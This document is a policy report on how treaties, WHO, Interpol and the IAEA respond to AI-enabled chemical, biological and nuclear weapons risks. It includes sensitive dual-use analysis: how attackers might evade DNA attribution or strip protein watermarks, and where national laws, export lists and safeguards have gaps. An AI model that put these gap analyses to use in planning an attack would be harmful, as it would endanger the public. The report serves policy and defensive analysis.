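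AI has shown some ability to recognise who engineered a piece of DNA, because genetic engineers have habits, such as favourite components and ways of joining them. In a 2020 public competition, teams trained software on more than 60,000 plasmids (small loops of DNA) from over 1,300 laboratories. The best entry picked the right laboratory more than 80% of the time, and included it among its top ten guesses about 95% of the time.

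The result is real, but it comes from an easy version of the problem, in which every laboratory had openly deposited its work in a shared repository and none was trying to hide. A secret weapons laboratory would not be on the list, so the software could only attribute its work to another laboratory. A careful attacker might also copy another laboratory's style to frame it, or let a design model make the choices that would otherwise reveal human habits. The method looks more useful for excluding suspects and suggesting where to look next than for identifying the culprit.

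Chemical investigators have a stronger record, which they built without AI. In 2017 the joint UN–OPCW mechanism matched impurities in the sarin used at Khan Shaykhun to ingredients from Syria's stockpile, which the OPCW had sampled before they were destroyed. Investigators would have no such reference sample for an unfamiliar agent designed by AI. The OPCW's AI group wants to validate predicted spectra, which could help identify the molecule but not its maker. The projects on chemical origins in the OPCW's research challenge are still at the research stage, and no OPCW finding on Syria is known to have depended on an AI model.

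Some researchers propose building hidden marks into AI-generated proteins so that investigators could trace them to a particular model. They have demonstrated this on computers. Marking would work best against people who use a company's online service, because anyone running an open model could try to remove the mark or choose a model without one.

### Fabricated evidence

Accusations of faked attacks were standard in Syria years before AI could generate convincing video. To address them, the Kafr Zeita investigators compared images with witness accounts, weather records, satellite pictures and a piece of metal. AI makes forgeries cheaper and lets one person produce many recordings that seem independent, which weakens the usual assumption that several matching videos are better evidence than one. It also makes genuine footage easier to dismiss. Russia answered the Ukrainian report by claiming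 the post was forged, without having to prove how.

A biological case would be more vulnerable to forged evidence. An accuser could publish an invented genome and claim it came from a patient, or a guilty state could release altered sequences that point to a foreign laboratory. Neither is known to have happened in an official investigation. Other laboratories could expose such a forgery by sequencing the original sample, but governments often guard samples closely during an outbreak.

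Investigators could also use AI to translate testimony, group duplicate videos and search collections as large as the 980 gigabytes in the Kafr Zeita case. These are sensible uses if people check the results against the originals. Software meant to detect fakes deserves more caution, because forgers can test their work against it before publishing. If investigators used AI to name a culprit, they would also have to let the accused state's experts examine the model and its training data. Otherwise the state could reject the result as easily as Russia rejected the Telegram video, and it would have better grounds for doing so.

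## National laws, Resolution 1540 and Interpol

Arms control treaties bind states, so they apply to a chemist or a company only through national law. A government has to make the prohibited conduct a crime, license trade in dangerous materials, and have police and prosecutors who can act on a tip. AI makes these laws and their enforcement more important, because a chatbot's advice is most useful to beginners outside state programmes, and the company that runs the chatbot is often in a different country from the user.

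### What the two treaties require

Article IV of the BWC requires each party to take "any necessary measures" against banned activities on its territory or under its control, which is less specific than Article VII of the CWC. UNODA's *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention* says the BWC measures depend on each country's circumstances and legal system.

| | BWC Article IV | CWC Article VII |
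|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties | Not mentioned, though review conferences have called for them | Required |
| Crimes by citizens abroad | Not mentioned | The criminal law must cover them |
| National office | Not mentioned; many parties have named contact points | Required |
| Reporting laws to other parties | Not mentioned; Form E of the yearly declarations asks for them | Required |
| Legal help for other parties | Not mentioned | Required, in an "appropriate form" |

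The OPCW monitors seven "initial measures" that every CWC party needs, including definitions, penalties and controls on listed chemicals. According to OPCW (2026), 131 of the 193 parties report laws covering all seven, and 36 report laws covering some. The other 26 have no law or have not reported one. In 2013, only 107 parties had laws covering all seven (OPCW, *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII*, 2025). Progress now comes one country at a time. The Marshall Islands, for example, passed its law in September 2025, two months after three of its members of parliament visited The Hague.

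Governments supply these figures themselves, and some cannot say exactly which of their own laws apply. Of the 27 states without a reported law in July 2025, only nine had answered that year's request for an update. Laws also go out of date. By July 2025, only 82 parties were known to have updated their national law to cover the nerve agents added to Schedule 1 in 2020. Another 12 were working on it, and the remaining 99 had done nothing or not told the OPCW. A state in that last group may still be able to punish someone who uses a Novichok as a weapon, but its customs and licensing officials may be working from the old list.

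Nobody publishes a comparable yearly count for the BWC. UNIDIR's *Soft Launch of the Biological Weapons Convention National Implementation Measures Database* describes a public, searchable database of national measures that governments can use to compare approaches and find gaps. The database does not certify that a country's laws are adequate. A 2022 review of Resolution 1540, cited by Alexanian and colleagues, provides one of the few global figures: 40% of UN members had export control lists for biological materials.

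Missing laws can limit what the police can do. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, killed 13 people when it released sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Krasny (2024) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that the cult had worked on chemical and biological weapons for years without the security services detecting it. Japan had no specific law against making sarin at the time of the attack, and its parliament passed one the following month.

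### Licences and lists

Export controls are usually stricter than controls on sales within a country. Alexanian and colleagues found that every state they knew to have DNA synthesis companies restricts the export of some genetic material. Domestic control lists often cover only whole pathogens. For example, those in Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea do not explicitly include synthetic DNA. A company in one of these countries might therefore need a licence to export a virus gene but not to sell it domestically.

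The United States controls some synthetic DNA domestically, but its controls on viral DNA cover only sequences that can produce infectious virus without further help. Alexanian and colleagues want states to extend their domestic controls to match their export lists. That would close a loophole for attackers who buy domestically. It would help less with AI-designed sequences, because most of the export lists they examined cover genes "specific to" a listed microbe, and a new design may not qualify.

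Licensing also fails when exporters and customs officers overlook the rules. In 2019 an Antwerp court convicted three Belgian companies of exporting chemicals to Syria without the required licences. The shipments included isopropanol, a common solvent and sarin ingredient that is not on the CWC's schedules. Belgium had a suitable law, but the chemicals had left the country years before the trial.

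The OPCW is drafting "Know Your Customer" guidelines to help sellers catch such orders earlier. Experts agreed on a draft in Nairobi in February 2025, and a larger group reviewed it that December. The guidelines are meant for smaller companies and for countries with limited resources, where sales staff may never have heard of the treaty.

BWC parties have asked less of one another. CBW Events' *National implementation at WG6* (2025) notes that national implementation had the shortest section in the August 2025 negotiating text. The BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft mostly encouraged governments to review their laws, adopt voluntary codes and name contact points. One paragraph mentioned "necessary measures" against the misuse of new technologies but did not describe any. Some governments lack the parliamentary time or money to do more. CBW Events adds that companies have helped weapons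 programmes without their governments knowing.

### Proving what someone meant to do

A prosecutor usually has to prove a suspect's purpose, and Krasny points out that this is difficult without concrete steps towards a weapon. In 2018 German police arrested a man in Cologne who had bought more than 3,000 castor beans online and extracted a small amount of ricin. A foreign intelligence service had helped to expose him with a tip about his purchases. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2020. The prosecutors had the beans, the ricin and bomb parts as evidence. They would have much less evidence against a suspect who had only questioned a chatbot.

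Chat records could still help, because someone who explains a plan to a chatbot leaves a dated account of it in their own words. But novelists, students and worried parents also ask about poisons, and a law that punished asking alone would catch many of them. An offence of preparing an attack should therefore require a further act, such as ordering materials.

Courts also need reliable laboratory results. In the OPCW's first trial test for biological toxins, 23 of 28 laboratories achieved the top score in analysing samples for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison. A second trial, on ricin, began in August 2025 with 26 laboratories.

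### Resolution 1540

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004, shortly after the exposure of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every UN member, so the resolution also covers countries that have not joined the BWC.

Resolution 1540 forbids states to give any form of support to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must pass and enforce laws that ban non-state actors from making, acquiring, transferring or using these weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financing. States must account for and secure related materials, police their borders and control exports. The resolution calls for "appropriate effective" laws but does not define the phrase, so a government can claim to comply with a minimal statute.

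A committee of the Council's 15 members, helped by a group of up to nine experts, oversees the resolution. It records each country's measures in a standard table and matches requests for help with offers. It does not investigate violations or punish anyone. About 185 states have reported to it at least once, but the resolution sets no timetable for updates, so some entries describe laws as they were many years ago.

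In 2022 the Security Council extended the 1540 Committee's mandate to 30 November 2032 and asked for a comprehensive review before December 2027. Some countries are preparing voluntary action plans that could give the review more recent information, and in 2025 the OPCW contributed to workshops for Cambodia's and Panama's plans. The committee could usefully ask governments during the review whether their laws cover DNA synthesis, remote laboratories and AI models, since the 2022 resolution already urges governments to consider rapid advances in science. The review falls in the same year as the BWC review conference, so in many small countries the same few officials will have to prepare for both.

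Some governments have objected to the resolution from the start because the Security Council's 15 members wrote permanent legal duties for every other state. Pakistan, then a Council member, raised this concern before voting in favour. India, which was not on the Council, warned against using Chapter VII to legislate. The objection is reasonable, since governments normally choose which treaties to join and the five permanent members can veto any change. But if the duties had been negotiated as a treaty, some states would probably still not have joined. The more practical problem is that the committee depends on states' goodwill and avoids grading them publicly, which makes weak enforcement easy to hide.

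### Whether the resolution covers models, designs and remote laboratories

Under Resolution 1540, "related materials" include goods and technology that someone could use to design or produce a banned weapon, if they are covered by a relevant treaty, multilateral arrangement or national control list. Model weights therefore count only where one of these covers them, and most national lists do not. In January 2025 the United States added the weights of the most powerful closed models to its export controls, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Open weights are harder to control because export rules generally exempt technology that is already public.

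The same test applies to a digital design. Instructions for producing a listed toxin may count as controlled technology even when sent by email. A published genome usually does not, and a newly designed molecule will not be on any list. Many countries also have a "catch-all" rule that requires a licence for unlisted goods or technology if the exporter knows, or the government has warned, that the buyer may want them for a weapon. This rule is the best legal tool for new designs, but it works only if the exporter or the government already suspects the buyer.

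The term "means of delivery" barely extends Resolution 1540 to AI. The resolution limits the term to missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so it could cover a purpose-built spraying drone but not a chatbot used to plan the drone's flight.

A remote laboratory is easier to cover, because its building, equipment and staff are in a particular country. If it makes a weapon for a customer abroad, the host state's law should apply, and the host must secure any related materials on the site. But a laboratory that receives a series of harmless-looking orders may not know what the customer is making, and the resolution does not specifically require it to check.

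The duty to punish assistance has a similar limit. It should cover an engineer who knowingly adapts a model for a terrorist group, but most criminal laws would not treat an AI company as an accomplice just because a stranger misused its product. States must also outlaw making a weapon with a hacked DNA synthesiser, the case that worries Borkar and colleagues. The resolution is much vaguer about whether states must require the machine's owner to protect it from hackers.

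### What Interpol can do

Interpol passes information between police forces and has no power to arrest anyone. Each member country has a national bureau connected to a secure network, through which officers can send messages and search databases of fingerprints, DNA profiles and stolen documents. Countries can also ask Interpol to publish notices. They use red notices to ask police to find and provisionally arrest a wanted person, blue notices to request information about someone, orange notices to warn of an imminent threat, and purple notices to describe criminal methods. Each country decides whether its police may arrest someone on the basis of a red notice.

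Interpol has specialist units for biological terrorism and for chemicals and explosives. They train police to work safely at contaminated scenes, run exercises with health and customs officials, and teach investigators to search the darknet for dangerous materials. This work is useful in countries where police and health officials rarely talk to each other. The units do not run their own criminal investigations.

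Article 3 of Interpol's constitution forbids it to take part in political, military, religious or racial matters. The rule helps rival governments cooperate against ordinary criminals. It also keeps Interpol out of many of the cases most important to enforcing the treaties, because scientists in state weapons programmes work for governments. For example, a request to arrest the Russian colonel whom Ukraine accuses of ordering tear gas attacks would probably fail, at least while Russia objected.

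### Work on AI and terrorism

There is little public evidence so far of AI-enabled biological or chemical crime. The nearest well-documented case involved a conventional bomb, which a man set off at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025. US prosecutors said the next month that he had asked an AI chat program about explosives. Interpol's main guidance on AI, written with a UN crime research institute, is about how police should use the technology themselves.

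The OPCW's working group on terrorism, which is open to all CWC parties, met three times in 2025. It heard talks on an EU programme for chemical security, the work of the UN's counter-terrorism office, and drones. The OPCW discussed AI elsewhere, at the Shanghai workshop and in the scientists' AI group. The terrorism group should take up that work too, because it brings governments together to discuss the people who might misuse the tools. Interpol and the OPCW can also raise the subject in a UN working group on emerging threats, where Interpol is the chair and the OPCW is a vice-chair.

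The OPCW's staff have more immediate worries about physical materials. In January 2026 they went to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons, but the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them in December and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The government opened an investigation. More than a dozen large containers for chemical ingredients had also been emptied. An armed group that found such material would need much less help from a chatbot to carry out a chemical attack.

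### A suspicious user in three countries

Suppose an AI company in country A notices a user asking how to purify a plant toxin and avoid attention. The user lives in country B and has ordered seeds and laboratory equipment from a supplier in country C. Each country has part of the evidence.

| Who needs to tell whom | Available route | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI company to police in A | A voluntary report, or a legal duty in some places | The company closes the account and tells nobody |
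| Police in A to police in B | Interpol, liaison officers or intelligence services | The user has hidden their location, or A distrusts B |
| Police in A or B to customs in C | The same routes, or contacts between customs services | Nobody knows about the order |
| Supplier to authorities in C | A licence application or a report of a suspicious order | The goods are unlisted and the order looks ordinary |
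| AI company to supplier | No established route | Privacy law, fear of being sued, or not knowing who the supplier is |
| AI company's records to a court in B | A formal request for legal assistance | Months of delay, during which the company may delete the records |

An AI company may never report a suspected threat to the authorities. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life, but lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. US law lets communications companies disclose messages in an emergency but generally does not require it. Elsewhere, the decision may rest with a safety team that sees only the chat and has to guess whether the user is serious.

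If the report reaches B, its police need a legal basis to act. A country with a full set of CWC laws can probably investigate an attempt to make a toxin such as ricin, which both treaties cover. One of the 26 states without a reported CWC law might have to rely on its general laws on murder or terrorism, which may not apply at such an early stage. The CWC also obliges A to give B appropriate legal help. If the user were growing bacteria instead, only the BWC would apply of the two treaties, and it has no such clause for criminal cases, so B would have to rely on other agreements.

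Country C has the best chance of stopping the plan, because it can hold the parcel. Castor seeds and ordinary glassware need no export licence, so customs officers would have no reason to inspect the parcel unless A or B warned them. A warning could also trigger the catch-all rule. But A may know nothing about the order, and B may learn of it only after searching the user's home.

Neither treaty provides a faster way to handle the case. The OPCW could advise B on the chemistry if B asked, but it has no police powers and no system for handling tips about individuals. The BWC's small Geneva office could do even less, and the 1540 committee does not handle cases. If the user worked for B's army, Interpol would have to stay out, and A would be left with diplomacy, its intelligence services and the treaty procedures for accusing a state.

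Banking provides a good model for reporting suspicious activity to governments. Banks must report suspicious transactions to a national financial intelligence unit, and these units exchange information across borders through a secure network. Governments could similarly name one office to receive reports from AI companies, DNA suppliers and remote laboratories. That office could connect a worrying AI chat with an order for DNA or laboratory work, which no company can do alone. It would need strict limits on what companies report and how long it keeps the data, since nearly all the people reported would be innocent.

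Some arrangements for preserving evidence already exist. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which has about 80 parties, requires each to run a 24-hour contact point and lets one party ask another to have computer data preserved quickly. It covers electronic evidence of any crime, so if A and B had both joined, B could use it to stop the company deleting the chat while a formal request was processed.

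## The World Health Organization: research oversight and outbreak response

A biological attack may first appear as a cluster of patients whom nobody connects with a crime. Police usually need a suspect before they can act, so health ministries would respond first. They would do so under the International Health Regulations, which WHO administers and which are binding on 196 countries. WHO also advises governments on overseeing risky research, but its advice is not binding.

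### The bird flu experiments of 2011

Dual-use research is work meant to do good that someone else could use to cause harm. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made viruses derived from H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. The researchers wanted to know whether it could evolve in nature to spread easily from person to person, and which mutations surveillance laboratories should look for.

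In December 2011 an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish two flu papers without the details that would let others repeat the work. In February 2012 WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, many of them flu specialists. They largely agreed that the journals should publish both papers in full after a delay, because they saw no practical way to give the missing details only to people who needed them. The American board reversed its position after reading revised manuscripts, and both papers had appeared by the end of June.

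The dispute came too late to affect the experiments, which both teams had already finished. Developers of biological AI models now face much the same problem of selective access when they withhold a capability from the public and must decide which laboratories may still use it.

### A voluntary framework for risky research

WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) combines biosafety (preventing laboratory accidents), laboratory biosecurity (preventing theft and misuse) and oversight of dual-use research. It encourages institutions to review risks earlier, and a university can use its checklists and six-step method to set up a board that reviews experiments before they begin. Governments are not required to follow the framework, and WHO cannot inspect a laboratory or stop an experiment.

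WHO's page on the framework's advisory body, *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences*, lists 20 members who serve as individuals for two years. WHO sought expertise in AI, among other fields. Members must declare their interests and keep the declarations up to date; BWC delegates are still debating such a requirement for their own science body. The group met five times between January 2024 and January 2025. It advises WHO and has no formal role under the BWC.

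WHO has also built a self-assessment tool, the Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool, with versions for countries and for institutions. According to UNIDIR, it takes users through a series of steps, gives them a risk score and suggests priorities. The score is reliable only if users answer honestly, so the tool is most useful to ministries that want to find their own weaknesses.

There is little evidence so far that countries are using the framework. WHO's *Malaysia advances responsible use of life sciences through national RULS workshop* (2026) describes officials, academics and companies using the tool in Kuala Lumpur to map the country's research and find gaps in its oversight. Malaysia has not yet written its national policy on dual-use research. WHO Africa's *Piloting of the global guidance framework* covers a pilot in Uganda. Neither example shows that the framework has changed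 or stopped an experiment.

WHO's guidance on AI is spread across several documents. Health Policy Watch's *Biosecurity Guide Warns of Risks from AI, Cyber-attacks and Amateur Experiments* reports that WHO's 2024 advice on laboratory biosecurity named AI among the possible threats. In September 2026, WHO (2026) published recommendations on the ethics review of health research that uses AI. However, ethics committees mainly protect study participants, and training a model on virus genomes may not involve any.

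Journal editors are closer to the problem because they decide whether to publish data and code. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* summarises a September 2025 meeting at which publishers discussed their differing definitions of dual-use research and how authors can publish elsewhere. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) acknowledges that there is no international standard for weighing the risks and benefits of such work, and that journals check for misuse inconsistently.

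WHO could ask its advisory group for a checklist on biological AI models, covering training data and the release of weights, that funders and editors could share. Funders matter more than editors here, since a developer can post a model online without submitting a paper. The group could build on RAND's existing grading of AI-enabled biological tools by risk.

### From the first patients to a declared emergency

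The Health Regulations are more demanding. They set out the steps from local detection to an international declaration, with deadlines for several of them.

| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Clinics and laboratories notice unusual illness; WHO also monitors public sources | None |
| Assessment | National officials judge whether the event could matter internationally | 48 hours for urgent reports |
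| Notification | The country tells WHO about a possible international emergency | 24 hours after assessment |
| Verification | The country answers WHO's questions about a report from another source | 24 hours for a first reply and the available information |
| Declaration | WHO's Director-General consults the country and outside experts, then decides | 48 hours to seek agreement with the country |

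Officials ask whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, they must notify the WHO. A few diseases, including smallpox, always require notification.

The duty to report also covers deliberate outbreaks. Under Article 7 of the text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a country with evidence of an unusual event that may become an international emergency must give WHO all relevant public health information "irrespective of origin or source". A government therefore has to report an outbreak even if it was caused by an attack or by an accident in the government's own secret laboratory, but it does not have to say which.

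Verification has a much weaker meaning at WHO than in arms control. It means that a state gives WHO information confirming the status of an event on its territory, so WHO relies mainly on the suspected state for evidence. WHO can offer to help assess the site but cannot enter without permission. If the state declines and the danger is great enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries. The Director-General can also declare an emergency over the affected country's objection, which no official can do under the BWC.

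Countries can be slow to answer WHO's requests for information, and the Regulations contain no penalty for missing a deadline. On 31 December 2019, WHO picked up public reports of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. It asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January, well after the 24-hour limit. The Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January.

AI can help most with detecting outbreaks, since software can search local news and health reports in many languages, although somebody still has to examine the patients. A test for a known stretch of genome might miss a microbe designed with AI, but sequencing a patient's sample would probably reveal it. Countries preparing for such microbes therefore need sequencing laboratories more than new reporting rules.

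### What changed in September 2025

WHO's members amended the Regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a new and higher level of alert, when a contagious disease is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing serious disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. Anthrax would not normally qualify because it rarely spreads between people, although an anthrax attack could still be an ordinary international emergency.

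Each country must also have a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations, and WHO must help countries get fair access to vaccines and other products. WHO already had to alert the IAEA immediately when a notification involved that agency's responsibilities, and a smaller change relevant to weapons extends this duty to other competent international organisations. The OPCW would be the obvious organisation to alert after a chemical release. No equivalent organisation exists for biological weapons, so WHO would have to decide whether to treat the UN itself as competent.

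The amended text applies to 182 of the 196 parties, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025 (New India Abroad, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, 2025). South Centre (2025), a policy institute of developing countries, attributes the other rejections mainly to worries about sovereignty and considers them misguided.

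### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Its preamble refers to the BWC, and it requires national prevention plans to cover laboratory safety and security, subject to national law and available resources (WHO, 2025). Countries can't sign the agreement until they have also adopted an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from their use. It needs 60 ratifications to take effect and will bind only the countries that ratify it.

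The annex deals with a grievance that led Indonesia to withhold bird flu samples from WHO in 2007. Companies had used such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under the agreement, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to WHO as they produced it, including at least 10% as donations, as The Peninsula reported.

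Negotiators disagree about who must sign up. South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) argues that the annex cannot oblige countries to share pathogens while letting the companies that use them choose whether to give anything in return. This follows from the agreement's promise to put both duties on an equal footing. But a company can often get the same pathogen elsewhere, so it has little reason to accept a costly contract.

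The negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September they were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and what role laboratories and databases should have, though delegates saw their positions converging. In November, Anne-Claire Amprou, a French ambassador who had co-chaired the talks on the main agreement, joined the leadership of the annex talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). WHO said that month that members still aimed to finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly. Ratification would take longer, so the agreement is unlikely to be in force by the BWC review conference later that year.

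### Whether the annex would reach AI training

Health Policy Watch's *WHO Member States Get Skeleton Draft on Pathogen Sharing* reports that an early draft of the annex would have put pathogen sequences in WHO-recognised databases and given each one a permanent identifier. The annex could affect AI developers by setting conditions for downloading those sequences, or by determining what benefits they owe if a model helps to create a product, but negotiators have not settled either issue.

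In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a note for the negotiators, Love (2026) explains why the second approach may fail. Training blends millions of sequences into the same model parameters, and later rounds of training change those parameters. Unless a model has memorised a sequence, nobody could prove that one country's virus led to a particular vaccine design. Love instead proposes letting companies sell pandemic products only if they have a contract with WHO, whatever data they used.

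That would be a better way to secure vaccines. Love's technical argument is weaker against a rule that applies whenever a developer trains on a listed sequence, because the developer could record its training data without measuring what each item contributed. But the rule would depend on honest records, and a developer could avoid it by using a copy from an open database.

The biosecurity question is who has the data. Scientists quoted in Down To Earth's *Civil society, scientists raise alarm over safety gaps in WHO pandemic pact* object to anonymous access and to the lack of a duty to track how people use the sequences. Health Policy Watch reported that China and Russia had proposed limits on biosecurity grounds. Love warns that tracking data after a download would make it harder to pool research in an emergency.

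Asking users to identify themselves, without making them wait for approval, seems a fair compromise. Identification would take legitimate researchers a few minutes and leave a record for investigators. It would do little to control AI training, since countries may also share the same sequences outside WHO's system and many virus genomes are already public.

### When the outbreak is an attack

WHO does not try to establish who carried out an attack. The Regulations confine it to public health, and their definition of a health measure excludes law enforcement and security. WHO also depends on governments to report outbreaks early, and they would be less willing to do so if a report might lead to an accusation. WHO specialists can support an investigation under the Secretary-General's Mechanism, but the UN is responsible for it.

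Health workers can also suffer when people suspect them of working for investigators. Before American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, the CIA used a sham vaccination campaign in Pakistan to look for his family's DNA. Militants there later killed polio vaccinators, whom they accused of spying. A medical team that collected evidence against a government or an armed group could lose access to its patients.

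Even so, doctors and investigators will need the same samples. A hospital laboratory tests a sample to identify the microbe and find out which drugs work, and the tests may use it up. Investigators want an untouched portion in a sealed container with an unbroken chain of custody. The earliest samples are the most useful to both, but doctors usually collect them before anyone suspects an attack. Laboratories could reduce the conflict by routinely storing part of every sample from an unexplained outbreak and keeping a log.

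The police might then want to keep the results secret. The Regulations require a country to share information but not physical samples, while the annex to the Pandemic Agreement would require it to share both. Negotiators should make clear that a government may keep part of a sample as evidence as long as it shares the rest. If the disease is contagious, the government should also publish the genome quickly. The sequence might help another attacker, but laboratories everywhere would need it to develop tests and vaccines for a microbe that is already spreading.

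### Emergency help under Article VII

Article VII of the BWC, which no country has ever invoked, obliges parties to help any party that asks, if the Security Council decides that a violation of the treaty has put that party in danger. A permanent member that carried out an attack, or protected the attacker, could veto that decision.

Review conferences have tried to soften this by stating that parties can provide emergency help before the Council decides. France and India have proposed a database of available assistance, and South Africa has proposed guidelines for requesting it. Both would be useful, but the treaty's Geneva office has no medicines or medical teams to send.

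An attacked country would do better to go to WHO first, because it can ask for help under the Regulations without alleging an attack. It could use Article VII to request what WHO is less able to provide, such as military decontamination units and transport aircraft. WHO may also respond slowly. Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014, but the Director-General did not declare an international emergency until August. The parties could prepare for both routes by agreeing on a standard request form that a health ministry could send to WHO and other governments on the same day.

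### What the American withdrawal removes

The United States, then WHO's largest donor, announced its withdrawal in January 2025 and left a year later. It had given about $1.3 billion for 2022 and 2023. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, which leaves less for the outbreak staff and laboratory support needed to respond to a deliberate epidemic.

WHO also lost American specialists who worked in its offices and a dependable flow of information from US health agencies. American officials can still share findings directly with other governments, but they can choose whom to tell. Even the older version of the Health Regulations may no longer bind the United States, because the rules apply only to WHO members and to non-members that accept them.

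The annex will be weaker without the United States, home to major vaccine makers and many of the leading AI developers. China has suggested giving access only to manufacturers based in countries that join the Pandemic Agreement. That would give other governments a reason to ratify, but it could also keep American companies from using the system's samples when the world needed their vaccines. The United States has also sought pathogen samples through bilateral health deals, which give companies a way to get samples outside WHO's system.

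The only two authorised stocks of live smallpox virus are in Atlanta and in the Siberian town of Koltsovo, and WHO teams have regularly visited both to check their safety and security. These visits are among the few international inspections of any dangerous pathogen. The United States could still admit the inspectors from outside WHO, and it should, because Russia would otherwise have an excuse to refuse them.

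## Nuclear treaties and security bodies

AI threatens nuclear controls less than biological ones, because bombs need fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction), which inspectors can still measure and detect by its radiation. AI might shorten the design work, but even a government with a perfect design cannot build a weapon without this material.

Making the material for a nuclear bomb has always been harder than designing one. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design within about three years. Pakistan, by contrast, needed years of engineering and foreign purchases to enrich enough uranium, even after A. Q. Khan brought it stolen centrifuge designs in the mid-1970s.

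### What inspectors would see of an AI-assisted programme

The NPT requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The state declares what it holds, and inspectors check the figures by adding a plant's receipts to its opening stock, then subtracting its shipments and closing stock. Anything left over is called "material unaccounted for".

The IAEA compares the result with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Suppose a large reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. The uncertainty is then 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants therefore also rely on cameras, seals and frequent checks.

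| Tool | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | A change to a plant that does not match its declared design; trade figures that disagree | Weapon design on a computer |
| Material accounting | Missing uranium or plutonium | Material the state never declared; losses smaller than the measurement error |
| Seals and cameras | An opened container or an unexpected movement of fuel | Anything outside the camera's view |
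| Environmental samples | Microscopic traces of enriched uranium or plutonium | Work without nuclear material; sites inspectors never visit |
| Additional Protocol | Uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and some research, with access at short notice | Theoretical research; activity in states that have not accepted it |

Environmental sampling is hard to defeat. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take swabs, but the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. The Additional Protocol is a voluntary agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997, after Iraq had run a secret programme alongside its declared one. More than 130 states have brought it into force. It gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice.

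The protocol also requires states to declare some research that uses no nuclear material, such as work on enrichment. A government would probably have to report training an AI model to improve its centrifuges, but probably not using AI to simulate a warhead, because the clause covers the production and handling of nuclear fuel and exempts theoretical work. The NPT bans manufacturing or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons, but lawyers disagree about how much design work that includes.

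Computer modelling of nuclear weapons can escape the usual checks, as Iran's case shows. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. Much of the evidence on Iran's weapons work came from other governments' intelligence rather than from inspectors' cameras or swabs. AI could do similar calculations faster without leaving more evidence for inspectors to find. AI would therefore help a government most before the government handled any uranium, when safeguards are weakest.

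### AI in the inspectors' own work

The IAEA has more data than its staff can easily review. Its cameras take huge numbers of pictures in which nothing happens, and machine learning can pick out the few that show a fuel container moving. Similar software can compare satellite images to find new buildings or unusual traffic, and search trade records and scientific papers.

Nuclear inspectors have two advantages that a biological verification system would lack. Declared nuclear plants follow fairly regular routines, so software has a good record of normal activity to learn from. When the software flags something odd, the IAEA usually has a legal right to send an inspector.

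In December 2025 the IAEA held a symposium in Vienna on AI and nuclear energy, but much of the interest there was in powering data centres. The agency has said far more publicly about what AI might do for safeguards than about how accurate it is. Saving an inspector hours of looking at empty corridors is useful even without an accuracy figure. Relying on the software to conclude that nobody diverted material would require much better evidence, and there are few confirmed diversions to test it on. AI also cannot remove the 80-kilogram uncertainty at the reprocessing plant, although it might help staff notice a suspicious pattern within it.

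### What the bombing of Iran did to inspection

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan in June 2025, and further strikes followed between February and April 2026. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, Rauf (2026) writes that the attacks ended the IAEA's "continuity of knowledge". This is an unbroken record, from seals, cameras and inspectors' visits, of where nuclear material has been since it was last measured. Rauf is a former head of verification policy at the agency and a fierce critic of the strikes.

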